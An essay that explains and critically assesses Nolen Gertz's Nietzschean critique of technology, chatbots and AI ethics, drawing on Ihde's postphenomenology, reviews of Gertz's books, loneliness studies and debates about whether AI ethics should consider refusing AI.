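# Nolen Gertz's Nietzschean critique of AI and AI ethics

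## Nietzsche's nihilism, Ihde's postphenomenology and Gertz's work

Nolen Gertz is a philosopher of technology who argues that people use devices to escape the burdens of being human, such as making decisions, being alone with their thoughts and answering for what they do. He bases this diagnosis on the work of Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900), the German philosopher who expected nihilism to dominate the next two centuries of European history. His method comes from Don Ihde, an American philosopher who studied how particular technologies change what people perceive and do. Since 2023 Gertz has applied this critique to AI, including chatbots, and to AI ethics, the academic, regulatory and corporate work on how to design and use AI. In his view, people working in AI ethics accept AI before asking whether anyone should adopt it.

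Gertz is Associate Professor of Applied Philosophy at the University of Twente in the Netherlands and a senior researcher at the 4TU.Centre for Ethics and Technology. His first book, *The Philosophy of War and Exile* (2014), is about how combatants experience war. *Nihilism and Technology* (2018) discusses Netflix, Fitbit, Twitter and Google, among other cases. Its updated edition, Gertz (2024), adds material on why AI "doesn't exist" and ChatGPT "shouldn't exist", including a chapter called "The AI Christ". *Nihilism* (MIT Press, 2019) is a short introduction to the concept. Gertz and Cahn's *Nihilism* (2026) is a Wiley-Blackwell reader of historical excerpts and contemporary essays, which one bookseller lists for July 2026 and another for February 2027.

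### What Nietzsche means by nihilism

In everyday speech, a nihilist is someone who believes in nothing. Gertz starts from a similar usage, in which nihilism means saying "who cares?", as the philosopher John Danaher notes in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Does Technology Induce Nihilism?* (2019). Nietzsche's sense is stranger and covers many people who care a great deal.

The best-known text is Nietzsche's *Parable of the Madman*, section 125 of *The Gay Science* (1882). A man runs into a marketplace in the morning with a lit lantern, crying that he seeks God. The bystanders laugh, because many of them do not believe in God. He tells them that God is dead, that they and he are the murderers, and that the earth has come loose from its sun. When they stare at him, he throws down the lantern and concludes that he has come too early, since news of the deed has not yet reached the people who did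 it. Nietzsche sends the madman to unbelievers, who gave up believing in God some time ago and have not noticed what else depended on that belief.

In *The Will to Power*, drawn from notebooks he kept in the 1880s and published by his editors after his death, Nietzsche writes that nihilism means "the highest values are losing their value" and the question "to what purpose?" has no answer (Anthony Ludovici's 1914 translation). In one long note, he explains how this happens. People had believed that the world had a purpose, a unity that gave each of them a place, and a truer reality behind appearances, and they judged its worth by those three things. Christian morality had also trained them to be truthful, which eventually made them admit that all three were inventions. The world then seemed worthless, although nothing in it had changed. Nietzsche argues that if purpose, unity and a "true world"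 never applied to this one, their absence is no reason to call it worthless.

In note 20, which bears most directly on Gertz, Nietzsche writes that people who have lost God still expect, out of habit, that their purpose will come from outside, so they look for another authority that can speak unconditionally. He lists conscience, reason, the herd, history and the happiness of the greatest number as candidates. People are drawn to all of these because they want to avoid setting a goal themselves and taking the risk that comes with it.

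So a nihilist in this sense can have firm values. Nietzsche argues for this in the third essay of *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887), which he finished and published himself. He says that human beings need a goal and would rather will nothingness than not will at all. A monk who fasts and prays all night has a strong will and exacting values, but those values treat this life as a wrong road that leads, at best, to another life. Nietzsche extends the charge to the monk's opponents, the atheists and scientists who pride themselves on having no faith. He says they are still not free spirits, because "they still believe in the truth". Someone who values truth no matter what it does to life has placed something above life and judges life by it, as the old religion did.

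The argument applies only to people who value truth unconditionally. An engineer who wants accurate measurements so that a bridge will stand values truth for the sake of something in this life, and the essay gives no reason to call that engineer a nihilist.

Gertz applies the idea of nihilism broadly. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Nihilism*, he thinks even optimism, idealism and sympathy can be nihilistic if they help someone evade reality. His main example of confident nihilism is transhumanism, the view that technology should overcome human biological limits, including death. Transhumanists have a strong sense of purpose, but they regard the body as a set of defects, and in his 2018 book Gertz calls their outlook "Traditional Moral Values 2.0", a phrase highlighted in a review for LSE. The diagnosis covers monks, atheists and Silicon Valley futurists, so it might seem to fit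 everyone, though Nietzsche makes an exception for art, which he says opposes the ideal behind these outlooks far more deeply than science does. Gertz also needs exceptions if calling one use of technology nihilistic is to distinguish it from others.

### The ascetic ideal and the priest

Nietzsche calls that ideal the ascetic ideal, a set of values that gives suffering a meaning by turning people against their own bodies, instincts and life. Its spokesman is the ascetic priest, a type Nietzsche finds in almost every age and at every level of society. The priest sees that people who suffer look for someone to blame, because anger at a culprit dulls pain. Among people too weak to strike back, this anger builds up as *ressentiment* and could tear a community apart. The priest agrees with sufferers that somebody is guilty, but tells them that they are the guilty ones. They then see their pain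 as punishment for sin and turn their anger on themselves, where it doesn't threaten the community.

The priest also has remedies, and Nietzsche describes five:

- People can damp down all desire and feeling until they are close to hibernation, which he calls hypnosis.
- They can fill their days with regular, mechanical work, which leaves little room in consciousness for pain.
- They can take small, dependable pleasures, above all the pleasure of helping others and feeling slightly superior to them.
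- They can lose themselves in a herd.
- They can whip up an excess of feeling, usually through guilt, that drowns the ache for a while.

Nietzsche calls the first four innocent by modern standards but the last guilty, because it leaves the sufferer sicker afterwards. Gertz adopts this list item by item in his five nihilism–technology relations, which describe how technologies help people evade life.

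Nietzsche's most basic objection to everything on the list is that the priest fights the sufferer's unhappiness but does not treat the cause of the sickness. Gertz repeats the point in an Irish Times interview, *Why Nietzsche wouldn't go near social media*, saying that Nietzsche likens priests to bad doctors. Their methods kept society from destroying itself but made its nihilism worse.

Two features of Nietzsche's account make it harder to apply to technology than this suggests. First, although the ascetic ideal looks like life turned against itself, Nietzsche explains it as a way for a weakened life to keep going, and he counts the priest among the great conserving forces. Relief that treats only symptoms may be what gets some people through. Second, Nietzsche thinks the cause that the priest neglects is largely physiological. His candidates include malaria, bad diet and the mixing of races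 and classes, a list that combines medicine with the racial theory of his day. Gertz needs a different cause, and he finds it in the human condition. Ma (2018), in a review of *Nihilism and Technology*, quotes Gertz's list of the burdens from which technologies promise freedom, which includes introspection, decision-making, weakness, loneliness and responsibility. It is less clear what it would mean to cure someone of having to decide things than to cure them of malaria. Gertz's criticism therefore has to concern how people bear a condition that they cannot remove, rather than a failure to treat its cause.

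### Passive and active nihilism

Gertz's answer to that difficulty is a change of attitude, from passive to active nihilism. The distinction comes from a few of Nietzsche's notes. Active nihilism is a sign of strength, in which a person or culture destroys the goals it has outgrown. In passive nihilism, which is a sign of exhaustion, the old values no longer convince, but nobody has the energy to attack or replace them. People turn instead to whatever relieves, calms or stupefies them, in religious, moral, political or aesthetic disguise. A nearby note on "self-stupefaction" mentions incessant work, small joys and emotional intoxication, much like the priest's list.

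In his preface, Ludovici describes the source as little more than a mass of notes and rough drafts, some of them hasty memoranda, so a reader should not expect a worked-out theory. Nietzsche distinguishes nihilists in these notes by how strong they are, while Gertz distinguishes them mostly by whether they ask questions. Gertz told The Irish Times that active nihilism is constant questioning of the values one has received, and that it is destructive in order to make room for "values that I can believe in". He describes passive nihilism as a kind of defeatism, in which people stop caring and go along with the default morality, whether Christian or consumerist. Both distinctions apply to the person in note 20 who looks for a new authority, because that person is too weak to set a goal and willing to accept one ready-made. In this combined sense, passive nihilism means responding to the loss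 of meaning by seeking comfort, distraction or an authority to decide for us.

Danaher doubts that Gertz is entitled to prefer active nihilism to passive nihilism. He separates metaphysical nihilism, the claim that nothing is really good, bad or obligatory, from practical nihilism, which is living as if that were so. Gertz writes about the practical kind and, as Danaher reads him, takes the metaphysical kind more or less for granted. But if nothing is really better than anything else, active nihilism is not better than passive nihilism, and recommending it only expresses a taste. The objection works if Gertz does hold the metaphysical claim. It is much weaker if he uses "nihilism" to mean evading life, since someone can condemn evasion without denying that anything has value. Gertz would still have to explain why evasion is bad, and that explanation would be an ordinary ethical argument.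 Danaher suspects this too, and finds the critique acceptable but much less novel without the metaphysics.

Sullins, in a review of *Nihilism and Technology*, objects instead that Gertz plays with Nietzsche's ideas more than he explains them, makes little use of the scholarship, and might have done better to build a concept of nihilism suited to the present. The differences between Gertz and Nietzsche over strength and the cause of suffering partly support this criticism. What Gertz says about technology can be true whether or not Nietzsche would have agreed, but these differences mean that Gertz cannot rely much on Nietzsche's authority to support his claims.

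### Ihde's four relations

Nietzsche wrote almost nothing about particular devices, so Gertz turns to postphenomenology, Ihde's approach to studying how particular technologies shape human experience and action. It grew out of phenomenology, which studies experience as people live it and treats it as a relation between someone and something. Ihde puts technologies into that relation. Ma relays an example from Gertz's book in which someone who stabs another person with a fork makes the fork a weapon and himself a potential murderer. The fork has no fixed essence apart from such uses, a feature Ihde calls multistability. Technologies are also not neutral, because each one amplifies some human ability while reducing the user's awareness of the part it plays.

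Ihde's *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990) distinguishes four human–technology relations, according to where the device stands between a person and the world.

In an *embodiment* relation, a person perceives or acts through a device without noticing it. Someone wearing glasses, for example, looks at the street through the lenses. Ihde writes this relation as (I–technology) → world, with brackets to show that the person and device work as a unit.

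In a *hermeneutic* relation, the person reads the device to learn about the world. Someone indoors who knows the scale can read a thermometer and understand that it is freezing outside without feeling any cold. The brackets now group the technology with the world: I → (technology–world).

In an *alterity* relation, the person deals with the device itself as something like another party. Someone using a cash machine enters a code, chooses from a menu and may have a request refused, all while paying little attention to the bank behind the machine. Ihde writes this relation as I → technology (–world).

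In a *background* relation, people don't focus on the device. Central heating, for example, keeps a room warm, but people notice it mainly when it breaks down.

A chatbot fits the alterity relation best. It replies to the user in ordinary language on almost any subject, so it resembles another person far more than a cash machine does. But a user who asks about a drug's side effects is reading the answer for information about the world, which is a hermeneutic relation. This is riskier than reading the thermometer, because the user can't tell from a fluent sentence how it is connected to the facts. The same model may also sort someone's email without being asked, which is a background relation. Embodiment fits least well, though a person who sends out text the chatbot drafted as his own words comes close to it. These classifications follow from Ihde's definitions, which are decades older than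 ChatGPT.

The scheme doesn't settle any of this. For example, it can show that a lonely person relates to a chatbot as they would to a companion, but not whether the person is finding company or avoiding it.

### Why Gertz joins the two, and why he passes over Heidegger

Gertz brings in Nietzsche because of that gap. He set out the plan in a conference abstract, Gertz (2016), *Postphenomenology and Nihilism*. There he observes that when a device disappoints its owners, they blame that device and buy another, but keep trusting devices in general. He calls this trust a faith. Postphenomenology can investigate how technology mediates faith, and Nietzsche can help investigate how faith mediates technology, meaning how people's existing values determine what they build and how they use it. Gertz suspects that technology is nihilism's greatest tool, even though technology is godless and nihilism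 grew up in religion.

Ihde's approach describes how a device such as a fitness tracker affects its wearer's sense of a walk. Combining it with Nietzsche's shifts the question to where the wish to have one's walks counted came from and what that wish is worth. So in the 2018 book, Gertz sets aside the debate over whether technologies make people better or worse and examines what people mean by "better" and "worse."

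Gertz takes Nietzsche as his guide rather than Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), although Heidegger wrote directly about technology and Nietzsche did not. Heidegger's central idea about technology is enframing, a way of seeing everything as a resource to use. A river becomes a supply of power, and eventually people become instruments too. As Poulos explains in *Netflix and Nil*, a 2019 review in *The New Atlantis*, Gertz accepts this critique but, following Ihde, rejects Heidegger's response. Heidegger hoped that people would recover meaning through thinking, which Gertz finds intolerably passive. Gertz also objects that Heidegger ends up blaming an outside influence, technology, for humanity's failure to reach its destiny. For Nietzsche, the problem begins with people's own wish to escape themselves, and only human action can fix it.

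The preference suits Gertz's argument. If technology were a fate that had overtaken people, they would not be evading anything, and he could not charge them with nihilism. Still, he keeps more of Heidegger than the contrast implies. Early in the same book, in a passage that Ma quotes, he writes that modern technologies seem to determine people's ends for them and enlist them in achieving those ends. That is close to Heidegger's picture of humans as instruments, and it fits poorly with the claim that the escape is people's own doing.

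## How technology serves nihilism, and how Gertz applies this to AI

People who sell labour-saving machines usually promise free time. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, gives its owner an extra half hour to spend as they like. Gertz calls this the "leisure-as-liberation" model of technological design. On this model, work stops people from living as they would choose, and a machine that does the work sets them free. Gertz traces the model from Aristotle through Marx to the present. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would not need slaves. In *The German Ideology*, Marx and Engels pictured a society in which someone could hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon and write criticism after dinner without making any of these a fixed trade.

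On this model, people know what they want to do and lack only the time. Gertz, following Nietzsche, objects that free time exposes people to burdens they would rather avoid, such as deciding what to do and being alone with their thoughts, so they fill it with more devices. Ma describes dehumanization as the other side of this liberation. The objection rests on Nietzsche's view that living consists in striving for goals. Someone who wants only to stay comfortable has turned against that striving, and a machine that removes effort may remove some of the striving too.

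This argument works better against leisure as a goal than against saving labour. A washing machine that frees someone to attend evening classes removes drudgery without ending their striving. Gertz proposes escaping the model by rehabilitating the concept of responsibility, which suggests that he is mainly concerned about people giving up their decisions along with their chores.

### The five nihilism–technology relations

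In his 2016 abstract, Gertz calls Nietzsche's five priestly remedies "human–nihilism relations". In his 2018 book, he gives each one a technological counterpart. Gertz's five relations depend on how a device helps a person escape something, unlike Ihde's four relations.

In Gertz's account, Nietzsche's *self-hypnosis*, the damping down of feeling, becomes *techno-hypnosis*. Danaher notes on Philosophical Disquisitions that Nietzsche saw the European fashion for Buddhism and meditation as a case of self-hypnosis. Gertz's main example is television, which people turn on to avoid sitting in silence and can now watch on trains, on phones and on watches. Streaming also spares them from choosing. In *Why we don't want freedom of choice*, an interview with the Leiden newspaper Mare, Gertz says that Netflix first presented itself as a huge library of films, then realised that viewers preferred recommendations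 and autoplay.

Gertz updates Nietzsche's *mechanical activity* as *data-driven activity*. A Fitbit extends the numbing regularity of work into spare time by prompting its wearer to move. Gertz told Mare that the usual target of 10,000 steps has no foundation and could as easily be 5,000 or 15,000. Miller, in *A Way out of Techno-limbo*, another review of the book, adds that people who concentrate on data about their health may stop paying attention to their health. Sullins also gives Amazon warehouse workers and Uber drivers as examples, but they fit less well. A warehouse worker follows a device's instructions because the job depends on it, which is evidence of the employer's power rather than a wish to escape oneself.

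In Gertz's account of technology, Nietzsche's *petty pleasures* become *pleasure economics*. Sullins explains that the crowdfunding site Kickstarter lets ordinary people enjoy helping the needy as rich patrons once did, by giving modest sums to the few applicants they find worthy. Gertz also includes Uber passengers and Airbnb guests and hosts, because they do a good deal of judging under the name of sharing. He includes the dating app Tinder too. In a passage Poulos quotes, he argues that its users' behaviour suggests they want to swipe on people more than to meet them, and that the app offers "the power of judging and the pleasure of cruelty". His evidence in the Mare interview is that very few swipes lead to a date. But that would also be true if users sincerely wanted a partner and were choosy, or if most of the people they liked did not like them back.

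Gertz adapts Nietzsche's idea of *herd instinct* into *herd networking*. Nietzsche thought that weak and unhappy people form communities to shake off their displeasure. Gertz grants that a herd gives its members community, strength and security, but as Miller reports, he thinks they give up individuality and autonomy in return. His main case is Facebook, whose users he compares to missionaries, though these missionaries write their own holy texts. Gertz also discusses emoji, an example Ma singles out. People who use emoji express their feelings in a ready-made set of symbols designed by companies, so they can't fully claim the language as their own.

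Nietzsche's *orgies of feeling* become Gertz's *orgies of clicking*, which include trolling, public shaming and online mobs. Nietzsche thought such outbursts harmed the people who had them, but online they also harm others. According to Greenaway's review for LSE, Gertz argues that technologies people use to distract themselves from their own suffering become technologies "for inflicting suffering on the world". For example, a person may feel better for an evening after joining a mob that gets a stranger fired.

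Uber appears under two headings because drivers and passengers relate to the app differently, which is consistent with what Ihde calls multistability. So nobody can tell from a device alone which relation a person has with it, or whether the person is escaping anything.

The five cases support a general argument. Reconstructed from the reviews and interviews, it runs roughly like this:

1. Being human involves burdens that nobody can remove, such as making decisions, being alone and answering for what one does.
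2. People want relief from these burdens, and they design and choose technologies that provide it.
3. The relief wears off and leaves people no better at bearing the burdens, so they need more of it.
4. Meanwhile they adopt the goals that come with their devices and stop asking which goals are their own.
5. Technology used in this way therefore deepens passive nihilism.

Few people would dispute that the burdens exist, but the claim about motives is harder to establish, because people have many reasons for watching a series or wearing a Fitbit. Gertz's argument depends mostly on this claim. When Mare pointed out that the public had become quite critical of Facebook and Twitter, Gertz replied that people were criticising the wrong thing: "The problem is us, the users." Greenaway quotes a similar point from the book. People say they can't believe they spent all day on the computer, when, according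 to Gertz, they should say they can't believe they aren't taking responsibility for it.

But Danaher reports that Gertz also gives examples of how companies perfect the addictive qualities of their entertainment. If design accounts for much of the time people spend on these services, that time is weaker evidence of a wish to escape. Design and the wish to escape can both be causes, but Gertz's examples don't show how much each contributes.

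### AI and the burden of self-determination

The main peer-reviewed statement of Gertz's views on AI is Beerends, Gertz and Aydin's *AI and the machinization of humans* (2026), in the journal *AI and Ethics*. AI researchers say they are building human-like intelligence, but the paper's abstract argues that they are redefining the human in mechanistic terms, and that this hides the opposite question of how people and societies are becoming more like machines.

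The article gives three examples of this "machinization". Computation replaces human thought, art and culture become subordinate to computation, and people passively accept decisions from statistics instead of actively making them. The abstract doesn't elaborate, but OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* does. It is a vendor's summary, apparently machine-generated, and so a much weaker source. It connects the examples with familiar worries that people accept a chatbot's answer without understanding how anyone would reach it, that generative models make culture more uniform by reproducing popular patterns, and that people defer to a recommendation because a computer produced it.

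Beerends, Gertz and Aydin then place these changes in a longer history. They draw on Lewis Mumford, a historian of technology who used the word "megamachine" for large organisations that use human beings as parts, and on Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and later criticised his field. On this account, people had begun to think of themselves as mechanisms long before anyone built a language model, which helps explain why they accept AI so readily.

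The article explains why anyone would want to become more like a machine by drawing on Nietzsche, the existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre and the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan for accounts of how people fail to cope with the human condition. OwnYourAI assigns a different burden to each thinker, which fits what each is known for. Nietzsche called the human being an animal whose nature is not yet fixed. Sartre thought that people are free and therefore responsible, and that they often deceive themselves about this, which he called bad faith. Lacan thought that people don't know what they want and look to an imagined authority, the "big Other", to tell them.

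According to Beerends, Gertz and Aydin, religion used to relieve people of the burdens of determining themselves and of not knowing what it means to be human. It offered fixed notions of human nature and shifted responsibility for who people are to a higher power. AI now seems to play a similar role, but the article concludes that trying to overcome these burdens with AI is undesirable.

A chatbot could be the new authority that, in Nietzsche's view, people look for after losing God. It will answer a question about whether to leave a marriage as readily as one about a train timetable, however often people ask. Poulos notes that Gertz had already called technology better than God in one respect, since it lets people escape their humanity without having to believe in anything. The comparison with religion is weakest here, because religions have usually asked a lot of believers, including fasting,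 confession and obedience. A chatbot's user can also get different answers by rephrasing a question, which believers could not do with commandments, and the user still has to choose one of those answers.

The article's examples also don't establish its opening claim that people are becoming more machine-like. Researchers could describe the mind as a computer without making anyone else think more mechanically. To show such a change, one would have to compare how people write, choose or argue with and without AI over time.

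Gertz addressed the appeal of AI more directly in "Irresistible Artificial Intelligence", a public lecture scheduled at Wageningen University for 27 October 2026. The University of Twente's announcement, *UT philosophy professor Nolen Gertz to give Studium Generale lecture on AI* (2026), raises the possibility that AI is so attractive because it lets people avoid deep existential questions, even as it makes their lives less meaningful, and the question of what this would mean for students and academics.

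An obvious rival explanation is that a student with an essay due tomorrow uses AI because it is quick. If convenience is the only reason, students should use AI most for tedious jobs, such as formatting a bibliography, and lose interest when it saves no time. If Gertz is right, they should also use it for questions that nobody else can answer for them, such as what to study or what they really think, even when asking takes longer than deciding.

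### A lonely person and a chatbot

Gertz takes up a harder case, the wish to talk to a machine, in an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, *ChatGPT: the route to loneliness?* (2023). He calls the wish disturbing yet understandable and offers two ways of looking at it. On the first view, someone who prefers a chatbot to a person does so because they want a monologue, and people talk back. The exchange is then like playing catch with a brick wall. The wall doesn't throw the ball back, though a player who doesn't understand geometry may find the ball's path surprising.

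The other, more favorable view is that talking to a chatbot might take users further outside their own experience than talking to a person would, because people hold back out of politeness and a chatbot feels no anxiety or shame. Users may also feel less shame. Gertz compares chatbots to cats and babies, which "do not judge us for our sins", so people can confess things to them that they would hide from a friend. The essay's introduction warns that even the most optimistic story of connection could lead to danger.

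The comparison with a wall is accurate in that no other person is taking part, on the usual assumption that a chatbot has no experiences of its own. It fits the chatbot's replies less well, because a language model learns from the writing of many people, and its reply can contain a fact or an objection that the user did not put in.

Suppose a man moves to a new city after a divorce, knows nobody there, and spends an hour every night telling a companion chatbot about his day. It isn't obvious which of Gertz's five relations this is. If he talks to avoid the silence in his flat, it resembles techno-hypnosis, although he is discussing his own life rather than getting away from it as a television viewer does. Herd networking fits his motive, since he wants company to relieve his unhappiness, but he isn't joining a group. If the app rewards him for logging in every day and he starts logging in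 for the reward, it becomes data-driven activity. If he works himself into a rage at his former wife each night and sleeps better for it, it is a private orgy of feeling. Techno-hypnosis is probably the closest, but only if the conversations numb him. The classification depends on what he is avoiding, so it can't be evidence that he is avoiding something.

Miller quotes a more useful sentence from the end of the 2018 book, in which Gertz's example of a nihilistic use of technology is cheering people up in a bad situation without asking what about it makes them unhappy. For the divorced man, the question is whether the conversations lead him to think about why he is alone and to do something about it. Phoning an old friend, joining a club or getting through an evening without the app would be evidence that they help him, while turning down invitations because the chatbot is easier company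 would point to escape. How he feels straight after a conversation doesn't show which it is, because Gertz expects both help and escape to feel good.

Much of the research measures feelings. De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. In one of their studies, the benefit recurred over a week of use. This counts against the idea that a chatbot is just an interactive form of television, but a week is too short to show whether people withdraw from their friends.

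In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text or one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations with it. Across these conditions, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, to depend on it more and to socialise less with other people, as Gertz would expect. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so the results can't show how they would have done without one. A stronger test would give a chatbot to some lonely people but not others, follow both groups for a year or so, and count how often they see other people.

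### Could anything count against the thesis?

Gertz's diagnosis risks fitting every possible case. In a passage Poulos quotes, he says that people may find their online activities meaningful, and may even be happy, but that this doesn't show the activities aren't nihilistic. So users can't refute him by reporting that they are content. They wouldn't necessarily escape the diagnosis by giving up their phones either, since someone who meditates instead is practising what Nietzsche regarded as self-hypnosis. If both watching Netflix and sitting in silence can count as evasion, we learn little about an activity from hearing it called evasion.

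Gertz has a partial answer. Danaher reports that he wants people to examine how they evaluate technology, and Miller finds no overt call in the book to give up the devices. On this reading, the five relations are questions for people to ask about their own habits, and questions don't have to be falsifiable. But Gertz also makes factual claims, such as when he told Mare that nihilism "is booming on Tinder", and those need evidence about what users want and do. His remark about questioning why people are unhappy suggests a way to get that evidence. Researchers could count uses of technology that lead people to question their circumstances, since each would be a counterexample.

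Danaher once argued that automation makes people passive, so he has some sympathy for Gertz, but he thinks Gertz worries too much about people retreating from reality. He argues that real things happen to people in virtual environments, and that some games may help them develop skills, including moral ones. He thinks escape does the most damage when it makes people passive. By this standard, the divorced man might be helped by using the chatbot to rehearse a difficult phone call, but harmed by only asking it every night to tell him that he was right. Gertz could accept this without changing his argument much, since his main complaint is also about passivity.

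Near the end of the book, Gertz groups the philosophers of technology Luciano Floridi, Peter-Paul Verbeek and Shannon Vallor with techno-utopians such as Ray Kurzweil. Sullins objects that this is close to a straw man. He says the three want to assess each technology separately, by whether it helps people flourish and become more ethical. The studies of loneliness support that approach, because the same kind of chatbot may help one user and isolate another.

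Poulos objects that Gertz, following Nietzsche, treats all Christianity as contempt for the body, although a long tradition from Aristotle through Aquinas holds that soul and body belong together in one world. This weakens the 2026 article's comparison between AI and religion. If religious belief need not be a flight from life, Gertz needs a separate argument to show that people who rely on AI are fleeing from life, even if AI has taken over part of religion's role.

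Miller doubts that Gertz's way out of passive nihilism can work. Sullins quotes a passage from the end of the book in which Gertz says passive nihilism is itself leading people toward active nihilism, because endlessly trying to become "better" eventually makes them ask what "better" means. Miller replies that people in a state of self-hypnosis and herd mentality are the least likely to start asking, and that "passivity begets passivity". Gertz can't answer that users are helpless, because he blames them for their situation and so must think they can change it. He could answer that many people already worry about their screen time, which Danaher reports as part of Gertz's account. But in that account people also know what streaming does to them and keep watching because they enjoy it, so asking the question has not yet been enough to change what they do.

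## The argument that AI ethics is unethical

In a talk called "Why AI Ethics is Unethical", Gertz argues that AI ethicists mostly don't ask whether anyone should use AI at all. One might expect them to ask this if people use AI to avoid deciding things for themselves. He gave the talk in Maastricht in March 2025, at the research day of an institute for mental health and neuroscience. He was due to give it again in Utrecht that November, at an event for PhD students in the ethics of technology, according to University of Twente's *UT philosophy professor Nolen Gertz to give keynote on AI ethics* (2025). The slides and the one-paragraph abstract are terse, so the premises below are a reconstruction.

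In the abstract published by the University of Twente, Gertz explains that by "unethical" he means that AI ethics is not ethics, rather than that it is wicked. He says people in the field begin from the thought that "AI is here" and then ask almost exclusively how to make it as ethical as they can. Accepting AI's existence and adoption from the start rules out rejecting it, and Gertz thinks ethics can't be genuinely critical without that possibility.

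In *Why AI Ethics is Unethical*, Gertz (2025) turns three traditional theories into questions he thinks ethicists should be asking about ChatGPT. A follower of Aristotle would ask who it helps people become, a follower of Kant whether using it is right in principle, and a follower of Mill whether using it produces the best outcome. A later slide gives unfavourable answers to all three, but not the reasoning behind them. According to Gertz, when AI ethicists hear that AI is destroying the planet, they want to limit the destruction, and when they hear that it is an existential threat, they want to control it. Either claim would be a reason to consider stopping, but on his account they go straight to managing the danger.

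The argument as a whole runs roughly like this:

1. AI ethicists start from the assumption that AI is here to stay.
2. They borrow principles from bioethics, which suggests that AI is as necessary as medicine.
3. In fact, AI is dangerous without being necessary.
4. People think they choose AI to serve their ends, but the available means come to determine the ends, and efficiency replaces human values.
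5. AI ethicists therefore leave out the question of whether to adopt AI, and what they do is not ethics.

The conclusion follows from the first premise alone if ethics must always leave room for refusal, which is doubtful. Military ethicists who work out how soldiers should treat prisoners take a war as given, and their work is still ethics. Gertz could reply that military ethicists also ask whether a war is just, and that a field that studied only the treatment of prisoners would be missing something important. That seems right, but then his charge applies to the field as a whole and doesn't count against an individual ethicist who works on, say, biased hiring software.

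### Is AI here to stay?

Some of the literature fits the first premise well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* starts from the fact that these technologies have a substantial impact, and its main question is what impact they should have. Alpsancar (2023), in *What is AI Ethics?*, describes AI ethics in practice as self-regulation, in which organisations write codes of conduct, develop products that follow them and check compliance through boards and audits. People who do this work have usually already accepted the product.

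Other work fits the premise less well. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) distinguishes three well-represented kinds with different research questions, so a single starting assumption is unlikely to cover them all. *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (Mühlhoff, 2025) calls for a more political ethics and points out that most AI depends on the shared habits of people who use digital media. If so, users help keep AI going and could stop doing so. The premise fits companies and auditors better than it fits academic philosophers.

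Gertz also draws on Weizenbaum, who compared the supposed inevitability of AI with that of the atom bomb. Calling something inevitable implies that nobody chose it and nobody has to answer for it, so an ethicist who opens a paper by calling AI inevitable also excuses the people who build it. But the excuse fails even when the prediction is true. An engineer who is sure that a competitor will build a system if she doesn't is still responsible for building it.

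The abstract also pairs the existence of AI with its adoption, although AI can exist without being adopted. Nobody can uninvent language models, but a school can keep them out of its classrooms. An ethicist can accept that AI exists and still leave open whether a school should use it. Gertz's criticism applies to those who move from accepting that AI exists to accepting its adoption, which is easy to do because "AI is here" can mean either.

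Legislators have also refused some AI outright. An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of people into fake nudes, has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Gertz counts regulations as part of AI ethics, so the ban is a counterexample to the claim that AI ethics never rejects AI. He could reply that banning one repellent use leaves every other use accepted. But people adopt AI one use at a time, in a classroom or a clinic, so they would mostly refuse it that way too. Gertz can still say that the question of refusing AI comes up for the worst uses and seldom for ordinary ones.

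Königs (2025), in *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the field is biased against AI. He blames the way universities organise it. AI ethicists comment on new technologies instead of working on old philosophical puzzles, they have to publish to keep their careers going, and an unwritten rule stops them from publishing papers that merely report something good. Reviewers would find it odd for a paper to announce that a new app was excellent, but not that it was very worrying. He adds that ethicists who join engineering projects can't just tell the engineers that everything is fine. Königs admits that his evidence is indirect, because moral claims can't be checked by repeating experiments, which is how psychologists discovered their replication crisis.

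Gertz and Königs can both be right, because ethicists can raise worries without recommending refusal. The ethicist on an engineering project has to find a problem, but has little reason to find one that would end the project. The incentives Königs describes could easily produce the papers Gertz complains about, which list many dangers and end with advice on safer design. Gertz remarks that asking how to make AI ethical creates new opportunities for grant funding. Königs's argument is more of a problem for Gertz's three verdicts on ChatGPT. Anyone who asks whether AI is a benefit or a risk has to count the benefits, and Königs gives a reason to suspect that ethicists undercount them.

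### The comparison with medicine

The usual four principles of bioethics are respect for autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm. In 2018, Luciano Floridi and colleagues recommended the same four for AI, along with a fifth, that people should be able to understand how a system works and who is accountable for it. Gertz objects that bioethicists had a reason for their approach that AI ethicists lack. Medical practices could be dangerous but were necessary, so somebody had to work out how to do them decently. By copying the principles, he argues, AI ethicists give the false impression that AI is necessary too.

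This account of bioethics is too simple. Bioethicists also discuss things nobody needs, such as purely cosmetic surgery, and things most of them reject, such as cloning a human being. They defend a patient's right to refuse treatment. A drug company generally has to show regulators that a new drug works and is reasonably safe before selling it, and most AI products face no such test. So anyone who took the comparison with medicine seriously would first ask whether a system should be used at all, which is what Gertz wants. His complaint works better against AI ethicists who borrowed the principles of bioethics but not the right to refuse or the burden of proof.

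Some critics are harsher on bioethics than Gertz is. *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), a post on the blog Biopolitical Philosophy, traces a line of "sell-outs", philosophers who use their skill in argument to defend the rich and powerful, from bioethics to AI ethics. Gertz can't easily go that far because he needs medicine as a respectable contrast to AI.

The contrast is hardest to maintain for medical AI. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI describes a study in which its diagnostic system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. These results may not hold for real patients, and a correct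 diagnosis helps most when there is a treatment. But if even part of the gap carries over, a hospital that refuses such a system will miss illnesses it could have caught.

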